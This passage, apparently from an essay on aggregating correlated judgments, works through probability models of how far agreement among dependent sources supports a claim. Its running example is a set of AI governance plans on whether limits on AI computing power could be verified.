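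If p is 0.7 and c is 0.2, the numerator for three unanimous sources is 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.343 = 0.414, the denominator is 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.082, and the ratio is 5.1. For nine unanimous sources the ratio is only 2.9, compared with about 2,050 if they were independent. The table shows results for a reader who starts at even odds on the claim.

| Unanimous sources | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the claim | Probability of a common source |
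|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 84% | 40% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 83% | 50% |
| 6 | 3.9 | 79% | 68% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 74% | 86% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 70% | over 99% |

The reader's confidence in a claim peaks at three sources and then falls, because each further agreement also makes a common source more likely. Nine independent sources would all agree only 4% of the time, but nine copies of one judgment would always agree. When all nine agree, the probability of a common source therefore rises from 20% to 86%. The claim has a 70% chance of being true if there is a common source and a 99.95% chance if there isn't. The reader's confidence is the average of these, weighted by the probability of each case, which at nine sources is 0.86 × 70% + 0.14 × 99.95%, or 74%.

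The fourth source's agreement lowers her confidence because, after three agreements, a fourth is slightly more likely if the claim is false (81%) than if it is true (80%). Three independent sources would rarely all endorse a false claim, so if the claim is false, they are probably repeating one mistake, in which case the fourth will repeat it too. If the claim is true, they may well be independent, and then the fourth could get it wrong.

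Even a small chance of a common source greatly lowers the ratio. If c is 0.01, the ratio is about 16 for nine sources and never exceeds about 33, however many sources agree. The drop is even larger if the shared cause would make everyone say yes regardless of the truth. With a 20% chance of such a cause, the ratio for nine unanimous sources is about 1.2, and it falls towards 1 as more sources agree.

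Gunn and colleagues (2016), in *Too Good to Be True*, studied the same effect in legal, archaeological and cryptographic examples. They found that if there is a small chance of a systematic failure, confidence in a claim can fall as the evidence for it seems to get stronger. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply the point to people who ask several AI models the same question. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

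They also calculate how often independent advisers should split, counting only splits with at least two advisers on each side. By their formula, nine advisers who are each right 70% of the time would split on 80% of questions. Twenty who are each right 90% of the time would split on 61%, although their majority would almost never be wrong. If a real panel splits less often than independent advisers would, its members may share errors, but the questions may also be easy, or some advisers much better than others. Sasahara and colleagues first allow for these other explanations, then call the remaining shortfall the "dissent deficit".

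A dissenter can therefore make the majority's view more credible. In the common-source model, copies of one judgment never disagree, so an 8–1 vote can happen only if the nine sources judged independently. The likelihood ratio in favor of the majority's view is about 377 for an 8–1 vote and 12.7 for a 6–3 vote, but only 2.9 for a 9–0 vote.

This assumes that copying is all or nothing. In an older model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. If that probability is one half and everyone who does not copy is right 70% of the time, a 9–0 vote has a likelihood ratio of 20 and an 8–1 vote has a ratio of 6.5, so dissent weakens the evidence. A dissenter among AI plans is a welcome sign of independence only if complete agreement was otherwise likely.

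### The same correlation can mean different things

In a second model, no source copies another, but some questions are harder than others. The competence for each question is drawn at random from a beta distribution, a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. With parameters 2.8 and 1.2, the average competence is 2.8/(2.8 + 1.2) = 0.7 and the error correlation is 1/(2.8 + 1.2 + 1) = 0.2, the same p and ρ as in the common-source example.

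If the claim is true and i sources have endorsed it, the next source endorses it with probability (2.8 + i)/(4 + i). If the claim is false, the probability is (1.2 + i)/(4 + i). The next agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by (2.8 + i)/(1.2 + i), which is 2.33 for the first source, 1.73 for the second and 1.17 for the ninth. This factor shrinks towards 1 but never reaches it, so each agreement adds some evidence. The nine factors multiply to about 24, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 96%, compared with 74% in the common-source model.

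Unanimity proves less in the common-source model than in the beta model, but the majority of a large crowd is right more often. In the common-source model, the majority of an unlimited crowd is right in the 80% of cases where its members judge independently and in 70% of the rest, or 94% overall. In the beta model, it is right whenever competence on the question is above one half, which happens about 82% of the time.

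Raising the ratio for a single source to the power of the effective number is an unreliable shortcut. For nine sources with ρ = 0.2, the effective number is about 3.5, and 2.33 to that power is about 19. This is close to the beta model's 24 but more than six times the common-source model's 2.9.

The table adds two more models with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. In Dietrich and List's, the evidence misleads 15% of the time and each source interprets it correctly 79% of the time. In the other, all sources are right on the easy 32% of questions and each is right 56% of the time on the rest. The middle columns give the likelihood ratio for 2, 3, 9 and 20 unanimous sources.

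| Model | 2 | 3 | 9 | 20 | Unlimited crowd is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources (ρ = 0) | 5.4 | 12.7 | 2,050 | 23 million | 100% |
| Common source 20% of the time | 4.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 94% |
| Shared evidence | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 85% |
| Competence varies (beta) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 24 | 74 | 82% |
| Some questions easy for everyone | 4.0 | 7.5 | 760 | 6.3 million | 100% |
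| Effective-number shortcut | 4.1 | 6.1 | 19 | 34 | – |

The four correlated models agree for two sources, because p and ρ determine everything about a pair. They nearly agree for three, where the shortcut is still a reasonable approximation. By nine sources, the ratios range from 2.9 to 760. The choice of model therefore hardly matters to a reader who has found two plans that support the working claim about verification, but it makes a large difference to one who has counted nine or twenty.

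The models diverge because p and ρ determine only the average competence and its variance. Unanimity among nine also depends on the average of (1 − p)⁹ across questions, which comes mostly from questions on which competence is close to zero. All nine sources are right about 17% of the time in the common-source model and 18% in the beta model. But they are all wrong 6% of the time in the common-source model, 0.8% in the beta model and 0.04% in the model with easy questions. So a reader who sees nine plans agree needs to know how often the whole field would be wrong together on a question like this one, which the error correlation doesn't measure because it averages over pairs.

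The model with easy questions shows that dependence need not weaken agreement as evidence. Its sources are exactly as correlated as those in the other models, but the correlation comes from questions on which everyone is right. If nine of them agree, the question was probably easy, and a reader should be nearly certain of the answer. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows more generally that shared causes of error leave even a very large committee with some chance of being wrong exactly when they can push its accuracy below chance. If they only make some questions less easy than others, the majority still approaches certainty of being right as the committee grows.

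Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, prove something similar for voters who need not be interchangeable. Two groups can have the same average competence and the same long-run variance in the share of correct votes (the lowest level to which the variance keeps returning as the group grows), yet the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows in one case and not in the other. Both outcomes are possible with an average competence of 0.7 and a variance of 0.042, which is the variance that ρ = 0.2 produces in a large group.

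Their successful groups contain a bare majority of voters who are always right, so it doesn't matter how often the others are wrong or how correlated they are. Their unsuccessful groups alternate between blocks of voters who copy one another and blocks who judge independently, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right. Whenever the copiers are in the majority, the group is right at most 70% of the time, and this recurs however large the group grows.

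### Good evidence has a high ceiling

Still, shared evidence is often excellent. Nearly everyone who believes that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old relies on the same measurements of radioactive decay, and that is no reason to doubt the figure. In Dietrich and List's model, if evidence points to the truth 99% of the time, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio is 99, and a reader who starts at even odds can reach 99% confidence.

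Many judges can be very useful in such a case, especially if the evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose the evidence points to the truth 99% of the time, but each judge interprets it correctly only 55% of the time. One judge is then right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 judges about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99% of the time. Unanimity is also worth more as the number of judges grows. Nine unanimous judges raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 85%, and thirty raise it to almost 99%. Dismissing their agreement because they all read the same papers would mean ignoring a lot of good information.

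But the judges can raise her confidence only as far as the ceiling, which depends on how reliable the evidence is. If the evidence pointed to the truth 80% of the time, the same thirty judges would raise her confidence to about 80%. Their agreement looks the same in both cases, so to know which ceiling applies she has to examine the evidence or find out how reliable evidence of that kind has been before.

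The ceiling may also vary between versions of the same claim. The plans that support the working claim rely on facts about today's chips. These facts are strong evidence that inspectors could find most of the computing power now in use, but weaker evidence that they could still enforce a limit after ten more years of improvements in algorithms. Agreement among the plans could therefore justify high confidence about the near term and much less about the long term, even if their authors were equally confident in both claims.

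New evidence can raise the ceiling, but more opinions on the old evidence cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a crowd could be infallible only if each member generates their own evidence, as when doctors each run a separate test on the same patient.

Suppose the published research can raise a reader's confidence that verification is possible to at most 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Two governments then run a trial in which inspectors try to detect a training run above an agreed limit. If the trial would succeed 80% of the time when verification is possible and 20% of the time when it isn't, and its errors are independent of those in the published research, a success multiplies the odds by 4, raising them to 16 to 1, or 94%. Ten more reviews of the published research would leave the reader's confidence at or below 80%. Further trials could raise it above 94%, but if they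 all relied on the same detection method, the possibility of a flaw in that method would set a new ceiling.

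## Estimating dependence from texts, track records and known ties

Every discount so far has depended on the error correlation ρ. The examples assumed a value for it, but a reader of real plans has to estimate it. She can look at how often the authors have been wrong together, who influenced whom, which mistakes their texts share, and what the authors expect one another to say. She can examine ties and texts now, but finding out what the authors expect would take a survey. Track records would be the most direct evidence, but they barely exist.

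### Errors on settled questions

The most direct way to measure ρ is to correlate errors on questions with known answers, as Kohli did with language models. Researchers at Delft University of Technology ran panels in which experts estimated quantities that nobody yet knew, along with test quantities whose true values were known. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, similarly used the test quantities to check whether the experts' errors were independent.

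They scored each expert's best estimate as +1 if it was above the true value and −1 otherwise, and then correlated the scores. One panel of eight experts estimated how released material disperses, for a joint study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission. Correlations between pairs of these experts averaged about 0.55 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. All eight experts guessed too low on 8 of the 23 test questions. If they had been just as prone to guess low but had erred independently, this would have happened on fewer than one question on average.

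To test independence, Kallen and Cooke counted how often each pattern of high and low estimates occurred and compared this with the frequency expected if the experts erred independently. They then simulated 500 independent panels, and none departed from the expected frequencies as far as the real panel did.

They ran the test on 26 panels and rejected independence at the 5% level in 12, which they thought might be less dependence than many people would have expected. But they also noticed that panels with more test questions tended to fail the test. In their list, 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 test questions failed, compared with one of the 14 panels with fewer. The panels that passed may have been just as dependent, but with too few questions for the test to detect it.

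Small samples are an even bigger problem for a reader who needs a value for ρ and not just a yes or no. Suppose she finds 20 settled questions that two authors both answered, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4. The standard error of a correlation r based on N questions is roughly (1 − r²)/√N, which here is 0.84/4.47, or 0.19, so the 95% range runs from about 0.03 to 0.77. If she applies this range to a group of eight sources, they could be worth anywhere from 1.3 to 6.6 independent sources. (A more careful method, Fisher's transformation, gives a range of −0.05 to 0.72, which is about as wide.) Narrowing the range to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take about 1,100 questions, slightly more than Kohli had.

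Measuring all 28 pairs among the eight sources helps. If every pair has the same true correlation and the errors are roughly normal, 20 questions narrow the range for that correlation to about 0.2 to 0.6, which makes the eight sources equivalent to between 3.3 and 1.5 independent ones. The improvement is modest for so many pairs because they all depend on the same 20 questions, and an unusual question affects every pair at once.

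A correlation also misses an error that never varies. Kallen and Cooke point out that when an expert's estimates all fall on the same side of the truth, there is no variance to correlate. If every author of an AI plan always underestimated how long treaties take to negotiate, the correlation would not reveal this shared mistake, which would appear only as low competence.

Even a measured correlation can be hard to use. Kallen and Cooke put the average correlation of 0.55 into a formula by Jouini and Clemen that combines experts' probability distributions while allowing for dependence. The result scored 0.0001 for calibration, where higher is better, compared with 0.15 for a combination with equal weights. The formula treats every pair of experts as equally dependent, which was far from true of this panel. On a second panel, of investment managers who forecast office rents, the formula did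 about as well as equal weights on a score that also rewards precise estimates. These results are another reason to prefer simple weights for AI plans.

People who write AI plans have few settled questions in common. Some of them publish forecasts of AI progress, and a reader could correlate the errors where two authors have answered the same question. She would have to assume that the correlation carries over to the subject she cares about, but two authors might make independent mistakes about next year's benchmark scores and still share one mistaken assumption about hidden chips. The Delft panels made this assumption easier by choosing test questions for the same study as the unknown quantities. There are no settled questions for the working claim itself.

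### Turning influence into a correlation

A reader who has no record of the authors' errors may still know who influenced whom. To turn this into a correlation, she can use the opinion-leader model that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, in which each voter adopts the leader's answer with probability π and otherwise judges independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works out the error correlation between two voters in this model. If the leader and the voters are all equally competent, it is

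ρ = π²

The correlation between two followers is π² because the leader links their errors only if both adopt his answer, which happens with probability π × π. Otherwise at least one of them judges alone, and their errors are independent. If each follower adopts the leader's view half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and any number of followers is worth at most 1/0.25, or four, independent authors.

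| Chance of adopting the leader's view (π) | Correlation between two followers | Eight followers are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 4.9 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An occasional borrowed conclusion therefore matters little. The formula also gives the copying rate π as the square root of the correlation ρ. The mean correlation of 0.39 among Kohli's models is what we would expect if each model copied an unseen leader 62% of the time.

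The table leaves out the leader's own plan. A follower's correlation with the leader is π, not π², because only the follower has to do the adopting. With one leader and seven followers at π = 0.5, the mean pairwise correlation is 0.31, and the eight plans are worth 2.5 independent ones instead of 2.9.

Authors may also be influenced by more than one person. If each author adopts one leader's view a quarter of the time and another's a quarter of the time, and the two leaders are independent, two authors share a leader only 12.5% of the time. Their correlation is then 0.125 and the ceiling is eight. A field with several independent leaders loses less to dependence than a field with one, even if authors in both fields think for themselves equally often.

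Karge also gives the formula for a leader whose competence, p̂, differs from the voters' competence, p:

ρ = π²p̂(1 − p̂) / [μ(1 − μ)], where μ = πp̂ + (1 − π)p

Here μ is how often a voter is right after allowing for the leader's influence. Suppose p is 0.6 and π is 0.5. If the leader is right 90% of the time, the voters are right 75% of the time and their correlation is only 0.12. If the leader is right 30% of the time, the voters are right only 45% of the time and their correlation is 0.21, which is below the 0.25 for a group with an ordinary leader. A reader who looked only at ρ would conclude that the second group was more independent than the ordinary one, and would miss that its agreement is slight evidence against the shared view.

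Influence also limits how reliable a large majority can be. If the leader is as competent as the voters, with p = 0.6 and π = 0.5, each voter is right 80% of the time when the leader is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong. The majority of a large group is therefore almost always wrong when the leader is wrong, and is right only about 60% of the time overall. For a large majority to be almost certainly right even when the leader is wrong, π has to be below 1/6, which means a correlation between voters below about 0.03.

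The hard part is finding π. One rough method is to list the claims in the supposed leader's text and count how many the follower also makes. Some overlap would occur anyway, because people who have never read each other often agree. If unconnected authors agree with the leader on a fraction b of the claims, and the follower agrees on a fraction a, then

π = (a − b)/(1 − b)

Suppose a follower agrees with 16 of a leader's 20 claims and unconnected authors agree with 12. Then a is 0.8, b is 0.6, and π is 0.5. Unconnected authors are hard to find in a small field. If the comparison group has also absorbed the leader's views, b is too high and the estimate of π is too low.

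Shared reading is sometimes easier to trace than personal influence. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how a decision-maker should combine experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. In a simple case, each author averages the results of ten equally good studies, four of which are the same for everyone. The errors of any two authors then have a correlation of 0.4, the fraction of the evidence they share. Eight such authors provide as much information as 2.1 independent ones, or about 21 studies.

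Together, however, the eight authors have read 52 different studies, the four they share and six more each. A reader who used their reference lists to find and average all 52 would have an estimate as precise as that of 5.2 independent authors. Averaging the authors' conclusions instead loses more than half of that precision, because it gives each shared study eight times the weight of a study that only one author read.

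Reference lists are available for most AI plans, so a reader can do this count now. It is only a rough guide, because authors cite works that did not influence them and leave out conversations that did. A critic and a supporter may also cite the same book. Alexander recommends a book by two of MIRI's leaders, which shows a tie between Plan A and MIRI, but not whether π is 0.1 or 0.7.

Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, and recorded how much public information each user viewed before making a forecast. Users who viewed more of it put less weight on their own private information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the group's consensus was less accurate because it left out useful private information. An author who reads every earlier plan before writing hers may likewise write a better plan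 but add less information to the plans as a group.

### Tracing shared code in climate models

Climate scientists face the same problem with the models they use to project future warming. They often report an equally weighted average across many models, as if the models were independent. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) looked for family relationships among the models by comparing how surface temperature or precipitation varied across space and time in baseline (control) simulations. They then used a clustering method to group models with similar output.

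The groups matched much of what was known about the models' origins. Models from the same institution strongly resembled each other, as did successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component. This check against known history showed that the method could recover many real ties from output alone.

Two years later, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) examined the next generation of models in a sequel also titled *Climate model genealogy*. The new models agreed better with observations than the older ones, and the poorest models had disappeared. But most were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models. The researchers concluded that the new models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation.

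The same reasoning applies to editions of a plan. The 2026 conference version of MIRI's draft agreement succeeds the 2025 draft, so a reader shouldn't count both. Ties between organisations are harder to estimate. Climate models share code that people can inspect, and their output for every region and season gives a clustering method plenty of data, whereas a plan offers perhaps a few dozen claims.

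Similar output can also result from accuracy rather than dependence. Two climate models with nothing in common would still produce similar maps if both were accurate, because both maps would resemble the real climate. Likewise, two plans may both include the claim that big data centres are hard to hide because the claim is true. To tell borrowing from accuracy, a reader needs similarities that accuracy can't explain.

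### Shared mistakes

Scholars who study manuscripts have long used such resemblances. Before printing, scribes introduced errors when they copied texts by hand, and later scribes copied those errors. Two manuscripts can share the correct wording simply because both descend from the original, but if they share an odd mistake, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a lost copy that contained it. The method fails when two scribes could easily make the same mistake independently, such as skipping from one line to another that ends in the same word.

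Mistakes also spread from website to website. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) gives two examples, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns the scholars' reasoning into an automatic method for finding copiers.

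In their illustration, five sources list where five researchers work. Only one source is entirely correct. Three others share the same wrong employers because two copied from the third, so a majority vote is wrong about three researchers. Two of the sources agree only on correct answers, which gives little reason to suspect copying.

To put numbers on this, let e be the probability that an independent source gets an answer wrong, k the number of equally likely wrong answers, and c the probability that a copier copies any given answer. Each comparison then multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other by one of these factors:

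Same wrong answer: ck/e + (1 − c)

Same right answer: c/(1 − e) + (1 − c)

Different answers: 1 − c

For an online test, Dong and colleagues set c to 0.8, e to 0.2 and k to 100. A shared wrong answer then multiplies the odds by about 400, a shared right answer by 1.2 and a disagreement by 0.2. They started from a 20% chance of copying, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten shared right answers raise those odds to about 1.5 to 1, while one shared wrong answer alone raises them to 100 to 1.

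The test used 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 bookshops on AbeBooks.com. The shops often gave different authors for the same book, so Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Choosing the most common list of authors was right for 71 books. Allowing for copying between shops raised this to 83, and also allowing for differences in the shops' accuracy raised it to 87. Allowing for accuracy but treating the shops as independent gave 79.

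Of the 2,916 pairs of shops that had at least ten books in common, the fullest version of the method flagged 508 as probably dependent. The ten shops that others seemed to copy most were large, but by the method's estimate they were right only about 75% of the time. A vote among those ten alone was right for 58% of the books.

The method is circular, because a reader must know which answers are wrong to detect copying, and must know who copied to work out which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues start with a rough guess at the truth, use it to estimate who copied, use those estimates to revise the guess, and repeat until the results settle. A reader of AI plans cannot do this with the main claim, because nobody knows whether it is true. But she can use minor facts she can check, such as a chip count, a date, a quotation or the terms of an old arms treaty.

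Suppose one plan misstates the number of inspectors that an old treaty provided for. A second author who drew on that plan might repeat the mistake half the time, since she could also omit the passage or correct it. An author who had not seen the plan might make the same mistake 1% of the time. The shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds that the second author drew on the first plan by 0.5/0.01, or 50. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 4 would now have odds of 50 to 4, a probability of about 93%.

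The result depends on the mistake being rare. If it also appears in a popular encyclopedia and 25% of independent authors would repeat it, the factor is only 2, and the reader moves from 20% to 33%. Dong and colleagues make the same point about wrong answers that many sources give. When the reader has only one mistake to go on, her starting estimate also matters. If she starts at a 5% chance of dependence, a factor of 50 takes her to 72%.

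Several shared mistakes are stronger evidence of dependence than one, but a reader can multiply their factors only if the mistakes occurred separately. Three mistakes in one borrowed paragraph are closer to a single piece of evidence. The absence of shared mistakes is weak evidence of independence. Even dependent plans will probably share few, because authors rewrite in their own words and colleagues check their drafts. If the second plan gives the correct number of inspectors, the factor is 0.5/0.99, and the odds of dependence, which were 1 to 4, fall only to about 1 to 8.

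Partial copying is harder to detect than wholesale copying. In simulations, Dong and colleagues tried to get one false answer accepted by adding planted sources to 25 honest ones, 20 of which were themselves copiers. Even a thousand planted sources failed when they copied everything from a single source, because the detection method recognised the copying. But six succeeded when each copied only half of its answers and picked the rest at random, because they looked independent. The views in an AI plan are much more typically half borrowed and half the author's own than entirely copied.

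A shared mistake also does not show who copied from whom, or whether both authors took it from another source. Two authors who asked the same language model for the treaty's terms, for example, could repeat one error without having read each other. The difference often doesn't matter when deciding how much to discount their agreement.

More importantly, an author may copy a fact from another plan, such as a chip count, without copying its conclusion, and still think hard about whether inspections would work. Shared mistakes are good evidence that a tie exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how strong it is. If an author who draws on another plan also adopts its verdict half the time, a 93% chance of dependence implies a correlation of about 0.46 for equally competent authors.

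### What authors expect others to say

Someone who knows that everyone has read a particular report will expect it to influence others, so her predictions of their estimates can reveal shared information. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll propose asking each person for her own estimate and her guess at the average estimate of everyone else.

Suppose several authors estimate how many years of serious effort rival states would need before they could verify limits on AI. The estimate in a well-known report is six. Each author also has private evidence, which she weighs equally with the report. The private evidence averages two years across the authors, which is the right answer, so their estimates average four. Each author assumes that the others have also read the report and have private evidence she can't see. Her best guess about that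 evidence is her own estimate, so an author who estimates four expects the others to average five, halfway between six and four.

The average estimate is four and the average expectation is five. The gap shows that the private evidence points to a shorter time than the shared evidence does, and that a simple average gives the shared evidence too much weight. Palley and Soll call the correction pivoting, because it moves the estimate further away from what people expected. If f is the average estimate and g the average expectation, the corrected estimate is

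f + (f − g)/(share of people with private evidence × weight they give it)

In the example, everyone has private evidence and gives it a weight of one half, so the correction is −1/0.5, or −2 years, and the corrected estimate is two years. An analyst usually knows neither number in the denominator. Palley and Soll therefore suggest a minimal pivot, f + (f − g), which makes the smallest correction the formula allows. Here it gives three years.

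In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes going twice as far, to f + 2(f − g). He proves that, for a large crowd that fits the model, two is the largest fixed multiple of the gap that never does worse on average than the simple mean, whatever the mix of people. In the example, it happens to give exactly two years.

Rilling tried the methods on twelve data sets, with panels of 46 to 165 people and tasks that included guessing the calories in pictured meals, the price of groceries, the winners of basketball games and the bias of coins. His version beat the simple average in all twelve, though in two the difference was not statistically significant. For calories, the typical error fell from 419 with the simple average to 399 with the minimal pivot and 382 with his version. With hindsight, the best correction would have been more than twice the gap in nine of the twelve data sets, so simple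 averages were giving shared information far too much weight.

In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, everyone saw some of the same flips, and some people also saw extra flips. When the extra flips differed from person to person, the minimal pivot cut the average's error by 29%. When those with extra flips all saw the same ones, it cut the error by only 8%. Small groups of AI experts may be more like the second case, with several insiders who have heard the same confidential briefing.

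Participants also used beliefs that the experimenters had not given them. Palley and Soll found that answers drifted towards 50%, perhaps because participants assumed that coins are fair, and that pivoting worked less well for heavily biased coins. Pivoting depends on people knowing which of their evidence is shared. Suppose eight authors have all found the same sales estimate, and each believes she found it privately. Each will expect the others' views to be further from her own than they are, and the correction will push the answer towards that estimate when it should push it away.

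The same two numbers can also give an estimate of ρ. In the example, an author whose private evidence led her to say three years would expect the others to average 4.5, and an author who said five would expect 5.5. Each extra year in an author's own estimate adds half a year to the average she expects from the others, so the slope is 0.5. If everyone has some private evidence of equal quality, the slope equals the weight each author gives her private evidence, and ρ is one minus the slope, which is also 0.5 here. Authors who share almost all their evidence expect others to stay close to the common view, whatever their own estimates, so the slope is close to zero and ρ is close to 1.

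This estimate has two opposing biases. Random errors in people's answers flatten the slope and make ρ look too high, while people's tendency to assume that others think as they do steepens the slope and makes ρ look too low. Rilling warns that errors in estimating the makeup of a crowd can make the corrected answer very inaccurate, so he prefers a fixed correction.

For a yes-or-no question, an analyst can compare the share of people who say yes with the share they predicted. If 70% of authors say that states could verify a limit on AI, but on average they expected 90% to say so, more authors doubt it than the group expected. That suggests that some of the doubters have private reasons.

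Unlike track records on verification, these data could be collected within weeks, because the authors are alive and can answer. But they have already published their plans, and an author who has read the other plans doesn't have to guess what their authors think. If every author knew the others' answers exactly, the average expectation would equal the average estimate, and the method would find no private information even if there was plenty. A survey would have to ask about something the plans leave open, such as how many undeclared chips a country could run for a year without being caught, and collect the answers before the authors discussed them. It would also need more people than the handful who write such plans, since the panels in Rilling's tests had at least 46 members. Engineers who run data centres and former arms inspectors could fill most of those places, and would probably bring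 more private evidence than another author of a plan.

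## Setting a range when dependence is only partly known

The methods for estimating ρ usually give a wide range, such as the 0.03 to 0.77 that comes from 20 settled questions. A reader who still has to judge how much the plans' agreement is worth can average over the range, assume the worst case, or work out which value of ρ would change her decision.

### Averaging over the possibilities

Suppose she has nine sources and thinks their correlation ρ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. The effective number of sources is 5 at 0.1 and 1.4 at 0.7, which average 3.2. At the mean correlation of 0.4, it is only 2.1.

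If the sources estimate a quantity and she takes a simple average, 2.1 is the better figure. The variance of the average increases linearly with ρ, so its expected value equals the variance at the mean ρ. Using 3.2 would overstate the precision by about half.

To find the weight of a unanimous yes, which neither number gives, she has to average the probability that all nine say yes if the claim is true, average the probability that they do if it is false, and divide the first average by the second. The table uses the beta model, in which some questions are harder than others, and assumes that each source is right 70% of the time.

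| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine say yes if the claim is true | 11.0% | 52.2% | 31.6% |
| All nine say yes if the claim is false | 0.14% | 14.73% | 7.44% |
| Likelihood ratio | 78 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the ratio of 4.2, she moves from even odds to 81%. If she averaged the two ratios instead, she would get 41 and reach 98%. If she used the ratio at the mean correlation, she would get 7.7 and reach 88%.

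Both shortcuts ignore that unanimity is a sign of dependence, as in the common-source model. Here unanimity raises the probability that ρ is 0.7 from 50% to 86%. The correct ratio is the one that about 1.7 independent sources would produce, which is below both 2.1 and 3.2.

Her result depends little on her starting probabilities for the correlation. If she puts 80% on the low correlation, the nine sources take her to 86%, and if she puts 20% on it, they take her to 79%. The kind of dependence matters about as much. The common-source model gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which takes her to 72%. If she can't choose between the two models, she can average their likelihoods too, which gives a ratio of 3.2 and takes her to 76%.

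Someone setting a range should not drop a hypothesis of extreme dependence just because it is improbable. Gunn and colleagues show why with a model of police line-ups. They assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that a biased line-up leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can justify 95% confidence in his guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

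The calculations above also assume that strong dependence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Gunn and colleagues consider the alternative with a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A test detects a trace element typical of British clay, but a few potteries added it to their pots. After a very long run of positive tests, the probability of British origin is near 50% if half of the contaminated pots are British, and near 80% if 80% of them are. To treat agreement among copied plans as similar support for a claim, a reader would need some reason to think that authors copy one another more when they are right.

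Averaging uses everything she knows, but requires her to assign probabilities to values of ρ that nobody has measured. *Ambiguous Correlation* (Epstein and Halevy, 2019) reports experiments in which people's choices reflected a lack of confidence in how uncertain events are related. Someone who can't honestly supply the probabilities may prefer a rule that doesn't need them.

### Assuming the worst

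De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, look for strategies that guarantee the highest average payoff whatever the correlation between the sources. In their example, a health agency has a drug for Covid, and its patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. The payoff is 30 for treating a Covid patient and −20 for treating a flu patient. One study found that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients cough. Another found that 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

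If the agency treats only patients who cough, it gains ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient, however the symptoms are related. If it treats only patients without a fever, it gains 6.5. If the symptoms were independent, the agency could raise its gain to 8.75 by treating both patients who cough and patients with neither symptom. But the two studies are also consistent with 10% of flu patients, and no Covid patients, having neither symptom, and the same rule would then gain only 7.5. A doctor who knew about this correlation would treat exactly the patients who cough, so no rule can guarantee more than 8.5.

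De Oliveira and colleagues prove that when there are two possible truths and two possible actions, using the best single source and ignoring the rest is a robustly optimal strategy. If one source is strictly the best, and every source could give any of its answers under either truth, this is the only robustly optimal strategy.

The proof describes a strategy by two numbers, the probability of acting if the claim is true and the probability of acting if it is false. A decision-maker using one source can achieve certain pairs of these numbers, and one who picks a source at random can also achieve averages of those pairs. Under the worst correlation, seeing every source's answer makes no other pairs possible. The expected payoff is linear in the two numbers, so an average of pairs never has a higher payoff than the best pair in it, which comes from one source.

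For nine unanimous sources that are each right 70% of the time, this policy gives an effective number of 1 and a confidence of 70%. Learning that all the correlation comes from a common origin doesn't help, because any pattern of correlation could have come from some common origin. But a reader who learned the exact correlation within one cluster of plans could treat that cluster as a single source and compare it with the others.

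The theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable each source is, but the result still holds if she knows only a range. With more actions she may need more sources, but when there are two possible truths she always needs fewer sources than she has actions. For example, if the agency also has a flu drug with mirror-image payoffs, it can guarantee 17 by using the cough to decide on the Covid drug and the fever to decide on the flu drug, but only 15 by using either symptom alone. A government choosing between no treaty, trial inspections and a full treaty would need at most two sources, one for each step up. With three or more possible truths, several sources can be useful even for a choice between two actions.

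Investors face a similar problem. *Portfolio Concentration, Portfolio Inertia, and Ambiguous Correlation* shows that an investor who is unsure enough about how returns are correlated should hold just one risky asset.

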